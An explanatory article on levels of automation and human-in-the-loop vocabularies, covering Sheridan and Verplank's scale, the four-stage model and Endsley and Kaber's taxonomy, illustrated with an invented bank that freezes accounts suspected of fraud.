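# Levels of automation and the human in, on and out of the loop

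## Supervisory control and the parts of an automated decision

Levels of automation and the "human in the loop" are two vocabularies for describing how a person and a machine divide the work of making decisions. Engineers speak of levels, which rank how much of a task the machine performs. The best-known scale, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, has ten levels. Lawyers, officials and military planners more often say that a human is in the loop if each decision requires human action, on the loop if a human can act but need not, and out of the loop if no human can act. Both vocabularies draw on control engineering and on human factors, the study of how people work with equipment.

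### From steering to supervising

A control loop keeps some quantity near a chosen value, called the setpoint. IEEE's *Control Systems* outlines a repeating cycle in which a sensor measures the state of a process, a controller computes a correction and an actuator applies it. A thermostat controls room temperature this way. Engineers call such a loop closed because each new measurement reflects the effect of the previous action. In an open loop, according to a control textbook from Pearson, the controller makes no use of a measurement of the output. An example is a heater on a timer, which runs for an hour however warm the room gets.

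A person can act as the controller. A pilot flying by hand repeatedly reads the instruments, judges the error and moves the stick. For some decades after the Second World War, much human factors research studied people in this role. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop of nine specialists, divides that history into three waves. Researchers first studied displays and controls, then treated operator and machine as one coupled loop, and then turned to the computer, which could run the loop alone and also advise the operator. By the time of the workshop, operators had spent about a decade moving into a new job, supervising machines that were otherwise automatic.

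The workshop called this job supervisory control and gave the term a strict and a loose meaning. In the strict sense, one or more operators set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes the loop through its own sensors and effectors. The loose sense also covers a computer that only condenses data for display, or that turns a short command into detailed movements without immediate feedback. Only a computer of the strict kind can act on new information with only blanket authorisation. The operator may not know which kind she is using, because she sees and acts through the computer in both cases. Unless qualified, the term is used here in the strict sense, in which a person directs and watches a machine that itself controls the task for stretches of time.

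The term "supervisory control" comes from the management of people. A supervisor gives staff general directions, and the staff work out the details and report back in summary. The cleverer the staff, the less the supervisor needs to be involved. One supervisor can also direct many subordinate controllers at once, so, as Sheridan and Hennessy noted, she cannot be aware of everything that happens in the system. In their simplest example, lift doors close by themselves, and the attendant only has to notice a passenger coming and press the button that reopens them.

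Sheridan and Hennessy described the supervisor's work as a cycle of five activities. She plans, which includes setting subgoals and deciding what to hand to the computer. She then instructs the computer, which other writers call teaching (for example, in *Telepresence and telerobotics*). She monitors the automatic operation and makes small adjustments to its setpoints. She intervenes when the automatic controller has to stop or hand over control, and she learns from what happened so that she can plan better. These activities repeat at very different speeds. Monitoring and adjustment repeat in a short inner loop, an intervention leads to new instructions after a longer interval, and the lessons take longest to reach the planning stage.

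How much of this the person does varies between systems. In nuclear power plants of the early 1980s, electronic triggers started emergency safeguards when something went badly wrong, but operators had to take the follow-up actions and managed less threatening faults entirely by themselves.

### Sharing control and trading it

Supervision does not specify whether the human and the computer work on the same thing at the same time. Following Sheridan, Inagaki (2003) distinguished shared control from traded control in *Adaptive Automation*. In shared control, the human and the computer work on a single function simultaneously, while in traded control only one of them is responsible for the function at a time, and the responsibility passes back and forth.

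A person and a machine can share work in several ways. The machine may extend what the person can do, as power steering does. The person can also help the machine, as on some aircraft where the pilot can add force to the controls when the autopilot's manoeuvre seems too weak. The machine may relieve the person of part of the burden, as when a lane-keeping system adds a little torque to the driver's steering. Or the two may partition the work, as when the driver steers and the computer holds the speed.

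Inagaki's main example of trading comes from the flight deck. An airliner needs lateral navigation, which keeps it on its route over the ground, and vertical navigation, which manages its climb and descent. Pilots usually do both at take-off. In the climb they may steer laterally and leave the vertical profile to the automation, in cruise they often hand over both, and in the descent they may take one back. Trading of this kind, unlike sharing, needs rules for when control passes, who receives it and who decides that it should pass. Sometimes control has to pass to the crew even though nobody has judged them the better choice. Inagaki imagined a crew who have set up an automatic landing when a strong south wind forces them to use the opposite runway, which lacks the equipment for one. They have to disengage the autopilot and fly the approach by hand, over mountains and with little time.

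### Function allocation and the Fitts list

Function allocation is the decision about which jobs go to people and which to machines. Inagaki listed three traditional strategies for it. Comparison allocation gives each job to the person or machine that does it better. Leftover allocation automates everything possible and leaves the rest to people. Economic allocation minimizes cost, so a person keeps a job whenever automating it would cost more than the wages.

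The comparison strategy has a founding document. Fitts, Frick and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, set out what people and the machines of their day each did better. Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, edited the work for the American board then planning the future of air-traffic control. The comparison, since known as the Fitts list, has eleven entries:

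| People appeared better at | Machines appeared better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly to signals and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing very large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts when needed | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
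| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Some of these entries were based on measurements. In one experiment, pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin levelling the aircraft after they were shown their instruments. An autopilot would have been much quicker. The authors acknowledged that other statements were little better than informed opinion. They also qualified the whole comparison by saying that nobody could foresee what machines engineers might build later.

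Fitts and colleagues also sketched four possible futures for the air-traffic controller: fully automatic control, automatic control with a human monitor, semi-automatic control in which people perform certain critical functions, and human control aided by better data equipment. They liked the human monitor least. They argued that people who have to watch for long periods with little to do become bored and inattentive, and that a person cannot take over sensibly in an emergency without having followed the traffic beforehand. They proposed that machines monitor people instead, for instance with equipment that prevents a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. They presented this view confidently, but they also listed the weakness of human monitors among the hypotheses that researchers still had to test in various kinds of work.

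*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) collects several objections to the list. Jordan argued in 1963 that designers should ask how people and machines complement each other instead of comparing them, because a machine can replace a person to the extent that the two are comparable. Dekker and Woods (2002) denied that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses to compare, because each new piece of automation changes the work and creates new human strengths and weaknesses. Fitts himself later called the attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

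Machines have also begun to surpass people at functions in the left-hand column. In 2011 de Winter and Dodou pointed to computers that did so, under certain circumstances, at chess, face recognition and lip-reading, and to machine learning as a form of inductive reasoning. People's advantage in the column has become less certain since then. De Winter and Dodou still defended the list as a simple theory that predicts that the functions machines perform better will end up automated. This defends the list as a description, but gives a designer little help with a particular system, where the answer depends on how good the specific machine and people are at the specific task. Inagaki reported Sheridan's complaint that such data are mostly unavailable. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, saw little progress on the allocation problem in more than sixty years.

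Another difficulty is that all three strategies assign tasks permanently. On the flight deck, a fixed allocation allows four designs: the pilots always handle both kinds of navigation, the automation always handles both, or each always handles one, in one of two arrangements. Inagaki found none of them practical. Designers therefore have to decide who does each task and when, and a description of the system has to include both.

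### The decision process and its default outcome

Flying an aircraft is continuous work, whereas many of the systems that now worry regulators handle separate cases, such as a loan, a diagnosis or a suspicious payment. The unit to describe in these systems is the decision process, meaning the whole path from an input to an outcome that takes effect. The description should state where the process begins and ends, because almost any automated system involves people at some point, if only to write the rules or answer complaints. Every automated decision has a human part if the process begins with the drafting of the rules, but many have none if it begins when a case arrives and ends when the outcome takes effect.

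The default outcome in a decision process is what happens to a case if the human does nothing. Two neighbouring steps on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, in the simplified version that Inagaki printed, differ only in this default. On the first, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. On the second, it acts unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. Both steps could use the same screen, with the same case, suggestion and buttons, but if the operator turns away to answer the telephone, the computer waits on the first step and acts on the second once the time runs out.

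Doing nothing can be unsafe. The collision-avoidance system that Inagaki described issues instructions to climb or descend, which pilots should begin to follow within five seconds. The system cannot move the aircraft itself, so if the crew do nothing, the aircraft stays on its course. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded at once to a warning of high ground but did not stow the speed brake, which they had extended earlier to descend. The brake stayed out by default. Inagaki held that a mechanism to retract it automatically at maximum thrust could have prevented the crash.

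### An invented example: a bank that freezes accounts

In this invented example, a bank uses a computer system to look for accounts involved in fraud. The system proposes 1,000 account freezes over a ten-hour day, and 50 of them are mistaken because the customer has done nothing wrong. A reviewer needs six minutes to examine a case properly, so reviewing every case takes 100 staff hours a day, or ten people working all ten hours without a break. The decision process starts when the system examines an account's transactions and ends when the account either freezes or stays open.

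All the supervisory roles apply here. Managers plan when they decide what kind of fraud to look for, and instruct the system when they set the score at which it proposes a freeze. Staff can monitor the proposals, intervene in one case or halt the system, and learn from customer complaints.

Now suppose that the bank assures its customers that a human is involved in freezing accounts. The assurance would be true under at least four arrangements:

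| Arrangement | What the reviewer does | What happens if the reviewer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Says yes or no to each proposed freeze | The account stays open |
| Veto | Can stop each freeze within a set time | The account freezes when the time runs out |
| Monitoring | Watches the running system and may step in, without a request about each case | The account freezes |
| After-the-fact review | Examines freezes already in force, and can lift them or have the system changed | The freeze stands |

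The last reviewer is outside the decision process because she sees the case only after the account has been frozen. She cannot prevent a wrongful freeze, though she may still be the person the affected customer most needs.

Approval and veto also have different effects when there are too few reviewers. Suppose the bank has one reviewer working the ten hours instead of ten reviewers. At six minutes a case, she can check 100 of the day's 1,000 proposals, and if she picks them at random, she will see about five of the 50 mistaken ones. The other 900 go unreviewed. Under approval, those accounts stay open, including about 855 that are rightly suspected, and whoever controls them can keep moving money. Under veto, all 900 accounts are frozen, including about 45 whose owners have done nothing wrong.

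## Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation

Approval and veto are levels 5 and 6 on the scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The scale comes from their 1978 technical report on underwater machines, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, and some of its features suit underwater work better than banking.

### Working at the far end of a slow link

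A teleoperator is a machine that a person controls from a distance, with sensors and a means of moving or handling things. Sheridan and Verplank reviewed how people use such machines to search the seabed, recover objects and manipulate equipment. The Office of Naval Research sponsored the research at MIT, according to the Naval Ocean Systems Center, which was developing a computer-assisted arm for a free-swimming submersible.

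The alternatives were poor. Divers were reaching the depths at which the work became too dangerous, and a crewed submersible needed an expensive pressure hull and life support. A machine with a fixed programme could repeat one job, but many undersea jobs were different every time. In a passage that Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) quote in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Sheridan and Verplank wrote that they neither had robots that could work entirely alone nor understood how to build them.

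That left a person at the surface steering the machine by hand, with a delay between command and response. Radio waves fade quickly in sea water, so a vehicle without a cable usually has to communicate by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres a second. At a distance of three kilometres, a command takes two seconds to arrive and the signal showing its effect takes another two to return. An operator who pushes the arm to the left sees nothing happen and pushes harder. Four seconds later she sees that the arm has gone too far, and her correction overshoots the other way. Engineers planning work on the Moon had met the same oscillation. Their solution was to put a computer at the remote end to close the control loop locally and react to hazards at once, while the person sent occasional instructions.

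A system under development in Sheridan's laboratory at MIT shows what this meant in practice. To have a mechanical arm take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed the arm on the nut and pressed a button to record the position. She then entered commands to grip with a certain force, make a half turn and pull. If the arm met strong resistance, the nut was still on the thread, and the program went back for another half turn. If the resistance was weak, the nut was free and the program ended. The operator could save the whole sequence under one button and take over at any moment by pulling on her control stick.

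In this system, the operator decides to remove the nut, and the computer determines after each turn whether it is off, so neither "manual" nor "automatic" describes the system. According to Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, he and Verplank proposed the levels to counter the popular notion at the time that a system was either automated or not.

### The table of 1978

The original scale was a three-page table. Johnson and colleagues, who work on teams of people and robots, describe its layout. One column described the interaction at each level in words, a second listed what the human did and a third listed what the computer did. Arrows between the human and computer columns showed which actions led to others. For example, a human request for options led to the computer getting them.

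Sheridan and Verplank built the levels from six functions:

- request options: ask what could be done;
- get options: find out what could be done;
- select action: choose one of the options;
- approve action: agree to the choice;
- start action: put the choice into effect;
- tell: report what happened.

The job itself consists of getting options, selecting an action and starting it, and at level 1 the human does all three. The table also included requesting, approving and telling, which, as Johnson and colleagues point out, need two parties. It therefore recorded both how the human and the computer divided the job and how they communicated about it.

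### The ten levels of 2000, applied to the bank

Most readers know the scale from a shorter version, with one line for each level, in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000). The two right-hand columns below are an addition that spells out what each line implies about who selects the action and who starts it.

| Level | What the computer does | Who selects the action | Who starts it |
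|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Human | Human |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Human | Human |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Human | Human |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Human, after the computer's suggestion | Human |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Computer, if the human agrees | Computer, after a yes |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | Computer, unless the human objects | Computer, when the time runs out |
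| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Computer | Computer |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if she asks | Computer | Computer |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | Computer | Computer |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human | Computer | Computer |

To apply the list to the invented bank, suppose the bank can respond to a suspicious account in five ways: freeze the account, block outgoing payments, hold a single payment, telephone the customer or do nothing.

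At level 1 the reviewer reads the transactions, works out what the bank could do, chooses a response and enters it herself. At level 2 her screen shows all five responses. At level 3 it shows perhaps two of them, freezing the account and telephoning the customer. She still chooses, but the computer has removed three options, including the mild one of holding a single payment, and a new employee may not know they exist. Johnson and colleagues use this kind of filtering to question whether supplying options is a lesser power than selecting one. At level 4 the screen shows only the suggestion to freeze the account. The reviewer can ignore it, and if she agrees, she still has to enter the freeze herself.

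At level 5 she no longer has that last task, because the computer freezes the account as soon as she says yes. She makes the same judgement as at level 4, and the account still stays open if she never answers.

The default outcome changes between levels 5 and 6. On a day with no reviewer, a level 5 system carries out none of the 1,000 proposed freezes, while a level 6 system carries out all of them. No other step on the scale changes what happens to an unattended case, because a freeze requires a human act at levels 1 to 5 but not at levels 6 to 10.

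Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the computer tells the human. At all three, the system freezes the same accounts at the same moment. At level 7, the reviewer receives a notice of every freeze, far more than she has time to investigate. At level 8, the system keeps a record that she can consult, but she has to think to ask for it, perhaps after a customer complains. At level 9, the system chooses which freezes to report. If it reports only those made with low confidence, the reviewer will never hear about an innocent customer whose account it froze with high confidence. These differences affect how soon anyone finds a wrongful freeze.

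At level 10 the system freezes accounts and ignores the reviewer entirely. The scale does not include the customer at any level. "Informing the human" means informing the operator, so a bank could run at level 7, report every freeze to its staff and leave customers to find out when a shop declines their cards.

Cummings reads the scale mainly as a ranking of authority, meaning who has the right to make the final decision, and much less as an account of how the human and the computer work together. That reading fits levels 1 to 7 well enough. But by level 7 the computer already has all the authority over the individual freeze, so levels 8 and 9 take information away from the human instead.

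### What the short list left out

The 2000 list is easier to remember than the original three pages of diagrams and usually appears in their place. Its largest omission is the column for the human's actions. The list describes almost entirely what the computer does, and at most levels the human only approves, vetoes or is informed. In the original, the human also requested options, asked the computer to select one and asked for a report.

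Only the human could request options, and only the computer could tell the human what it had done. From this, Johnson and colleagues infer that the supervisor starts the activity and has an unstated duty to watch it. That describes the operator of an underwater arm, who wants a nut off a bolt and sets the machine to work on it. It does not describe the bank's reviewer, because customers' transactions trigger the fraud system, which produces 1,000 proposals a day whether or not anybody asks for them. The reviewer has to keep up with these proposals, while the underwater operator can start the next task when she is ready. The two jobs could still share a level on the short list, because it does not specify who starts the process.

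The wording of level 6 also changed. In 1978 the computer informed the human "in plenty of time to stop it", but by 2000 it allowed her "a restricted time to veto". If the bank's reviewer needs six minutes but gets only two before each freeze takes effect, she can stop a freeze only by guessing. This arrangement meets the 2000 wording but not the 1978 wording, and a designer who knows only the short list would have no reason to notice the problem. Johnson and colleagues observe that the original list also has a gap, because level 6 depends on the human being able to stop the computer, yet stopping is not among the six functions.

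Two smaller omissions were the table's title, "Levels of automation in man-computer decision making for a single elemental decisive step", and a footnote that allowed for other variations. The footnote shows that the ten levels were never a complete list of the possible arrangements.

### A rank for one step

The last words of that title limit the scale to one elemental decisive step, a single point at which a person or machine decides what to do. Most work contains many such steps, each of which can have its own level. The bank's system might pick out suspicious accounts at level 10, since nobody hears about the accounts it passes over. It might freeze accounts at level 5, with a reviewer approving each freeze, while staff lift freezes without any help, at level 1. Describing the bank's system as level 5 would cover only one of these three steps. Parasuraman and colleagues partly addressed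 this problem by giving separate levels to four stages of a task, from acquiring information to carrying out an action.

The limit applies to the top of the scale too. A level 10 system ignores the human at one step but may still be under human control in every other respect. The bank's managers could let the system freeze accounts without consulting anybody and still switch it off in the evening. Johnson and colleagues make a similar point about the cars in the Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless vehicles held by the American defence research agency DARPA. The cars could count as fully autonomous at the required task of completing a set course, but they might have been far from autonomous at fetching groceries. Johnson and colleagues add that almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough.

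The numbers on the scale rank the levels but don't measure the distance between them, so level 8 is not twice as automated as level 4. The steps between levels also differ in their effects. On the day when the bank has no reviewer, moving from level 5 to level 6 changes the outcome for all 1,000 accounts, while moving from level 7 to level 8 changes it for none.

For the same reason, averaging levels across the steps of a system makes no sense. Suppose design A has one step at level 2 and another at level 9, while design B has both steps at level 6. The averages are 5.5 and 6, so B seems more automated. Squaring each level's number preserves the order of the levels, which is the only information a ranking contains. But A now averages 42.5 and B averages 36, so A seems more automated. The result therefore depends on how the levels are numbered. Johnson and colleagues go further and doubt that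 the levels form a true order at all.

Johnson and colleagues quote Sheridan's later remark that the published descriptions of the scale had been "taken more seriously than were expected". They suggest this may be because researchers had extended a table about single steps to cover all the activity of large teams of people and machines. In *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan reports the criticism that the scale gave designers no guidance, and replies that he and Verplank never intended it to.

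This is a fair defence of the 1978 report, which used the levels to lay out the available designs. It is a weaker defence of the 2000 paper, which Sheridan also co-wrote. Parasuraman and colleagues presented their model as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and to what extent, and it was their short list that other authors reprinted. Cummings, who spent more than a decade teaching engineers to consider the human early in a design, makes a more modest claim. She considers the levels imperfect but thinks they helped engineers picture the range of possible designs and gave them a language for arguing about it.

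## The four-stage model of where automation sits

A level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale describes one decisive step and leaves out whatever the computer did before it. A bank reviewer who picks a response with no help is at level 1 for that step, even if software chose the account she reviews and the transactions on her screen. In their 2000 model, Parasuraman and colleagues separated four kinds of function a machine can take over: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. Each has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can combine four different levels.

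*The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a National Research Council study that Wickens and Parasuraman helped to edit, contains a forerunner of the four-stage model. This earlier model has three dimensions because it combines acquiring and integrating information into one, called "information automation". The study also describes the two ends of the range of automation. In total manual operation, a person performs the function continuously, with no machine control. In total automation, the machine does everything, including monitoring the function, and people see the end product but not how the machine arrived at it.

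### The stages and their human counterparts

The four stages follow a simple account of how people process information, in which a person senses something, interprets it, decides what to do and responds.

| Stage | What a person does | What a machine can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Directs her eyes and ears and attends to some signals | Senses and records data, then sorts, highlights or filters them |
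| Information analysis | Perceives consciously, holds facts in mind and draws inferences | Predicts future values, or combines several values into one |
| Decision and action selection | Chooses among alternatives | Recommends an option or chooses one |
| Action implementation | Responds by hand or voice | Carries out the chosen action |

Parasuraman and colleagues kept the ten-level list for decision and action selection. They expected the other stages to have levels too, though not necessarily ten, and described them mostly by example. In acquisition, a machine at a low level moves a sensor around to scan for data. At a moderate level, it puts the incoming items in order or highlights some of them. Filtering is a higher level because it removes items from view. In analysis, projecting a single value into the future is a low level, and merging several variables into one is a higher level.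 In implementation, the level depends on how much work people still do by hand. A photocopier that sorts and staples, for instance, is at a higher level than one that only copies.

Many of the paper's examples come from air traffic control. Radar acquires information by sweeping the sky in a fixed pattern, and some military radars lock on to the targets they detect. On the controller's display, each aircraft has a data block, a label with details such as its identity and altitude. Software could highlight the block of an aircraft that may have a problem, or list the flights in order of priority.

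Automation at the analysis stage does some of the controller's mental work. When two aircraft approach converging runways, she has to picture how far apart they will be where their paths meet. A display aid can project one aircraft onto the other's path, so she sees the gap directly. She still decides whether to slow one of them. Software that told her which aircraft to slow would also automate part of the decision stage.

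Implementation can be automatic even when a person makes the entire decision. For example, each air traffic controller is responsible for one sector of airspace and hands aircraft over to a colleague as they leave the sector. Once the controller decides to hand over an aircraft, a single key press can complete the transfer.

For future air traffic control, Parasuraman and colleagues favoured high levels of automation for information acquisition and analysis, provided the equipment was reliable, and lower levels for risky decisions. They reached these recommendations using a procedure based on human performance, reliability and the consequences of errors.

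### A profile of the bank's system

A stage profile lists the level of automation at each of the four stages. The profile below describes the invented bank under approval.

| Stage | What the computer does | What the reviewer does | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Collects payments, log-ins and device details from every account | Nothing | High |
| Information analysis | Combines these data into a fraud score | Can read the transactions behind the score | High |
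| Decision and action selection | Proposes a freeze when the score passes a set value | Says yes or no | 5 of 10 |
| Action implementation | Blocks the account after a yes | Nothing | High |

If the bank switches from approval to veto, the decision level rises from 5 to 6 and the other three rows stay the same. The profile shows that the decision stage changed, but not that an action now goes ahead, instead of being held, when nobody responds.

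Other systems have different profiles. Parasuraman and colleagues gave the example of a missile-defence system with high levels in the first three stages and a low level in the fourth, because a person keeps control of the launch. In the bank's handling of complaints, all four levels are low if an employee looks up the account, works out what happened, decides to lift the freeze and enters the correction.

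The four levels partly depend on one another. A system that decides and acts without consulting anybody must also have a high level of automation at the implementation stage, since no person is left to carry out the action. The link between analysis and decision is looser. A program that recommends medical treatments usually relies on its own diagnosis, but it could work from a doctor's instead.

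### Two screens that leave the choice to the reviewer

Suppose the bank stops proposing freezes. A reviewer decides what to do about an account without any recommendation, then presses a key to have the computer do it. The bank is considering two screens. One shows an account's transactions in date order, with no marks or comments. The other lists accounts by fraud score, highest first, with a red flag beside the 1,000 accounts whose scores pass the set value.

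The two designs automate the decision and implementation stages to the same level, and with either one the bank could say that a human makes the final choice. They differ in the two earlier stages. Even the plain screen automates these to some extent, because somebody programmed which details it shows and how many months it goes back. The ranked screen automates them much more, and it narrows the reviewer's choice in several ways.

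The ranking determines which accounts the reviewer has time for. One reviewer can examine only 100 of the 1,000 flagged accounts a day, so if she starts at the top, she leaves the 900 with the lowest scores unexamined. The software doesn't hide those accounts, but the 101st stays open because of its place on the list, and nobody has judged whether it should. With ten reviewers, the bank would examine all 1,000 accounts in a day, and the ranking would affect only how soon it got to each one.

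Analysis can also remove the information a reviewer would need to treat accounts differently. If she sees only whether an account has a flag, she can consistently freeze every account, none, only those with a flag or only those without one. The first two rules ignore the flag, and the last would be perverse. If she uses the flag sensibly, she freezes exactly the accounts that the computer marked.

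A numerical score gives her more freedom, because she can choose her own cut-off. But she still has to treat two accounts with the same score alike, even if one is being used by a customer on holiday and the other by a thief. The transactions might reveal the difference, for example through a hotel booking followed by payments in the same town, but she cannot see it from the score alone.

Most real screens would let her open the transactions behind a flag, so nothing is strictly lost, and how much her view narrows depends on whether she opens them and has time to read them. But the ranked screen still changes her task, because she may only look for a reason to reject the flag instead of working out what is happening on the account, as she has to with the plain screen. The best reason might be in a record the software didn't check, such as a branch note saying that the customer mentioned her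 trip.

The ranked list can still be more useful than the plain screen because it narrows the reviewer's attention. If she had to look for fraud by opening accounts at random, she would mostly review innocent customers. How much the list helps depends on how good the ranking is. But a human makes the final choice with either screen, so a customer who is told only that can't know how much of the outcome the computer has already determined.

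### Endsley and Kaber's ten levels

Mica Endsley and David Kaber also divided work into four functions, but combined them into a single list of ten levels. Endsley and Kaber (1999), *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, presented this taxonomy as a way of keeping operators involved in the work. Kaber and Endsley (1997), *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, had already printed the full table. They meant the taxonomy for manufacturing, remote manipulation, air traffic control and piloting, where people handle several goals and competing tasks with little time.

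Monitoring means scanning displays to perceive the system's state. Generating means working out options or strategies, selecting means deciding on one of them, and implementing means carrying it out. In the table, "both" means the human and the computer share the function.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
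| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
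| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Four functions with three possible entries each allow 81 combinations, and the taxonomy names ten of them. Their order is partly a matter of judgement, because a higher level can give the human a larger part in some functions. From level 6 to level 7, the computer takes over generating, but the human regains sole control of selecting. From level 7 to level 8, the computer takes over selecting, but the human regains a share in generating. The name of the ninth level, "supervisory control", has a narrower meaning here than it did for Sheridan and Hennessy, whose supervisor could plan the work and give the computer new instructions.

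Separating generating options from selecting one improves on the four-stage model, which puts both into decision and action selection. At level 7, rigid system, a person makes the choice, but only from options that the computer supplies. The bank would have a rigid system if its screen offered the reviewer only a freeze or a telephone call, with no way to hold a single payment. At level 5, decision support, she could add that option herself.

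On the other hand, the taxonomy has no column for analysis, and its entry under monitoring is the same from level 2 to level 9. It therefore puts the bank's plain screen and its ranked screen at the same level, batch processing. In both, the computer helps with monitoring, the reviewer generates and selects the response, and the computer implements it. The four-stage model separates the two screens easily.

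Kaber's team later applied the taxonomy to a real aircraft, the MD-11 airliner, in a project for NASA. *Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation*, from Mississippi State University and SA Technologies, reports that the researchers first sorted the flight-control functions into monitoring, planning, decision-making and control action. They then identified who performed each function in each mode of the automatic flight system and matched the results to the ten levels. Most modes matched low levels, and often only helped the pilots carry out actions. To model the higher levels, the team had to assume an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning, which could generate flight plans, evaluate them and choose the best. The taxonomy could therefore describe designs that the MD-11 did not yet have, but several of its distinctions had no working example on the aircraft.

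Endsley's later *Situation awareness and the future of automation* uses a shorter list of levels, which runs from fully manual work through aid with implementation, aid with decisions and supervisory control to full autonomy. The list groups monitoring with the integration of information, which restores part of the missing analysis function, and it allows the level for a given task to change over time.

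### Where analysis ends and decision begins

The four-stage model separates analysis from decision for a reason of principle. An analysis describes the world, so later events can show whether it was right. If the bank's system estimates that an account has a 30 per cent chance of being fraudulent, the bank can check afterwards whether about 30 per cent of the accounts with that estimate were fraudulent. A decision also depends on how bad the possible mistakes are. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore held that automating the decision stage requires assumptions about how good or bad each outcome would be, whether or not anybody writes them down.

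A threshold is where these values enter. Let *p* be the probability that an account is fraudulent, *L* the loss from leaving a fraudulent account open and *H* the harm from freezing an innocent one. Leaving the account open has an expected cost of *pL*, and freezing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*H*. If these are the only two options and a correct choice costs nothing, freezing is cheaper when

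*p* > *H* / (*H* + *L*).

Suppose one bank considers an open fraudulent account nine times as bad as a wrongful freeze. Its threshold is 0.1. A second bank considers the two mistakes equally bad, so its threshold is 0.5. An account with a probability of 0.3 is frozen at the first bank and stays open at the second, even though both banks have the same customer, the same data and the same accurate estimate. (These costs and probabilities are as invented as the rest of the example.)

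The score becomes a decision once a threshold ties it to an outcome. In the invented bank, managers set that threshold before the day's cases arrive. They choose the rule, but if freezes follow automatically, the computer makes the selection in each case.

The red flag is harder to classify because it is based on a score, which is analysis, but highlights some accounts, which Parasuraman and colleagues would count as acquisition. Their example of a highlighted data block has the same difficulty, since software must infer something about an aircraft before marking it as a potential problem. The flag also needs a threshold, which reflects somebody's view of which accounts are worth a reviewer's time.

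Changing the label from "freeze" to "suspicious" does not necessarily move the flag back into analysis, because the flag still determines the outcome if the bank instructs its reviewers to freeze every flagged account. The same flag is closer to advice if reviewers investigate each account and often leave flagged ones open. The software could be identical in both cases, so a designer cannot place it in a stage by reading the code alone. She also has to know what people do with its output, which may change even if the software does not.

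### Overlapping stages and loops

Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledged that their four stages greatly simplify human thought. They wrote that in most tasks the stages depend on one another and overlap in time, and that people may work in cycles of perception and action instead of moving once from a signal to a response. They defended the division as a practical starting point for design, not as a settled account of how the mind works.

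Some researchers doubt its practical value too. Jamieson and Skraaning found, from twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, that human factors models had been of little use in predicting how operators performed. In reply to related criticism from Kaber, Wickens (2017) argued in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying some parts of the theory and elaborating others could meet some of the concerns about its use in design. That dispute is mainly about prediction, and a profile can accurately record which functions a machine performs even if it predicts poorly how well people will work with the machine.

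The model is hard to use even for description when a process loops back to an earlier stage. A radar that locks on to a target uses the result of an analysis to direct its next acquisition. At the bank, a reviewer who is unsure about an account might telephone the customer, which is both an action and a way of acquiring information. Holding a payment can also produce information, because an innocent customer may ring to ask where the money went, and her explanation becomes evidence. A designer can draw a profile for each pass through the stages, but a single profile of the whole case would have to combine automatic acquisition at the start with a human conversation in the middle.

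Longer loops connect one day's cases to the next. Suppose the bank uses the reviewers' findings to improve its fraud score. With one reviewer working from the top of the ranked list, those findings cover only the 100 accounts with the highest scores. If the system has wrongly given a certain kind of fraud a low score, she will not reach those accounts, and her findings will not correct the error. The bank could find such errors by having her spend part of the day on accounts picked at random from further down the list.

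## What happens to the human as automation rises

A stage profile lists the functions left to a person, but not how well she can still perform them after months of working with the machine. Operators who have handed a task to automation are often slow to notice when the automation fails, and they perform the task badly when they take it back. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. In policy, "out of the loop" describes a human who has no power to affect a decision, whereas an operator with the performance problem may have full power to intervene but lack the awareness or skill to use it well.

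### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of the problem, is mainly about industrial plants where computers controlled the normal process and people stood by for abnormal conditions. Bainbridge observed that designers who distrust operators automate whatever they can, which leaves the operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. Operators have to monitor the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes both jobs harder.

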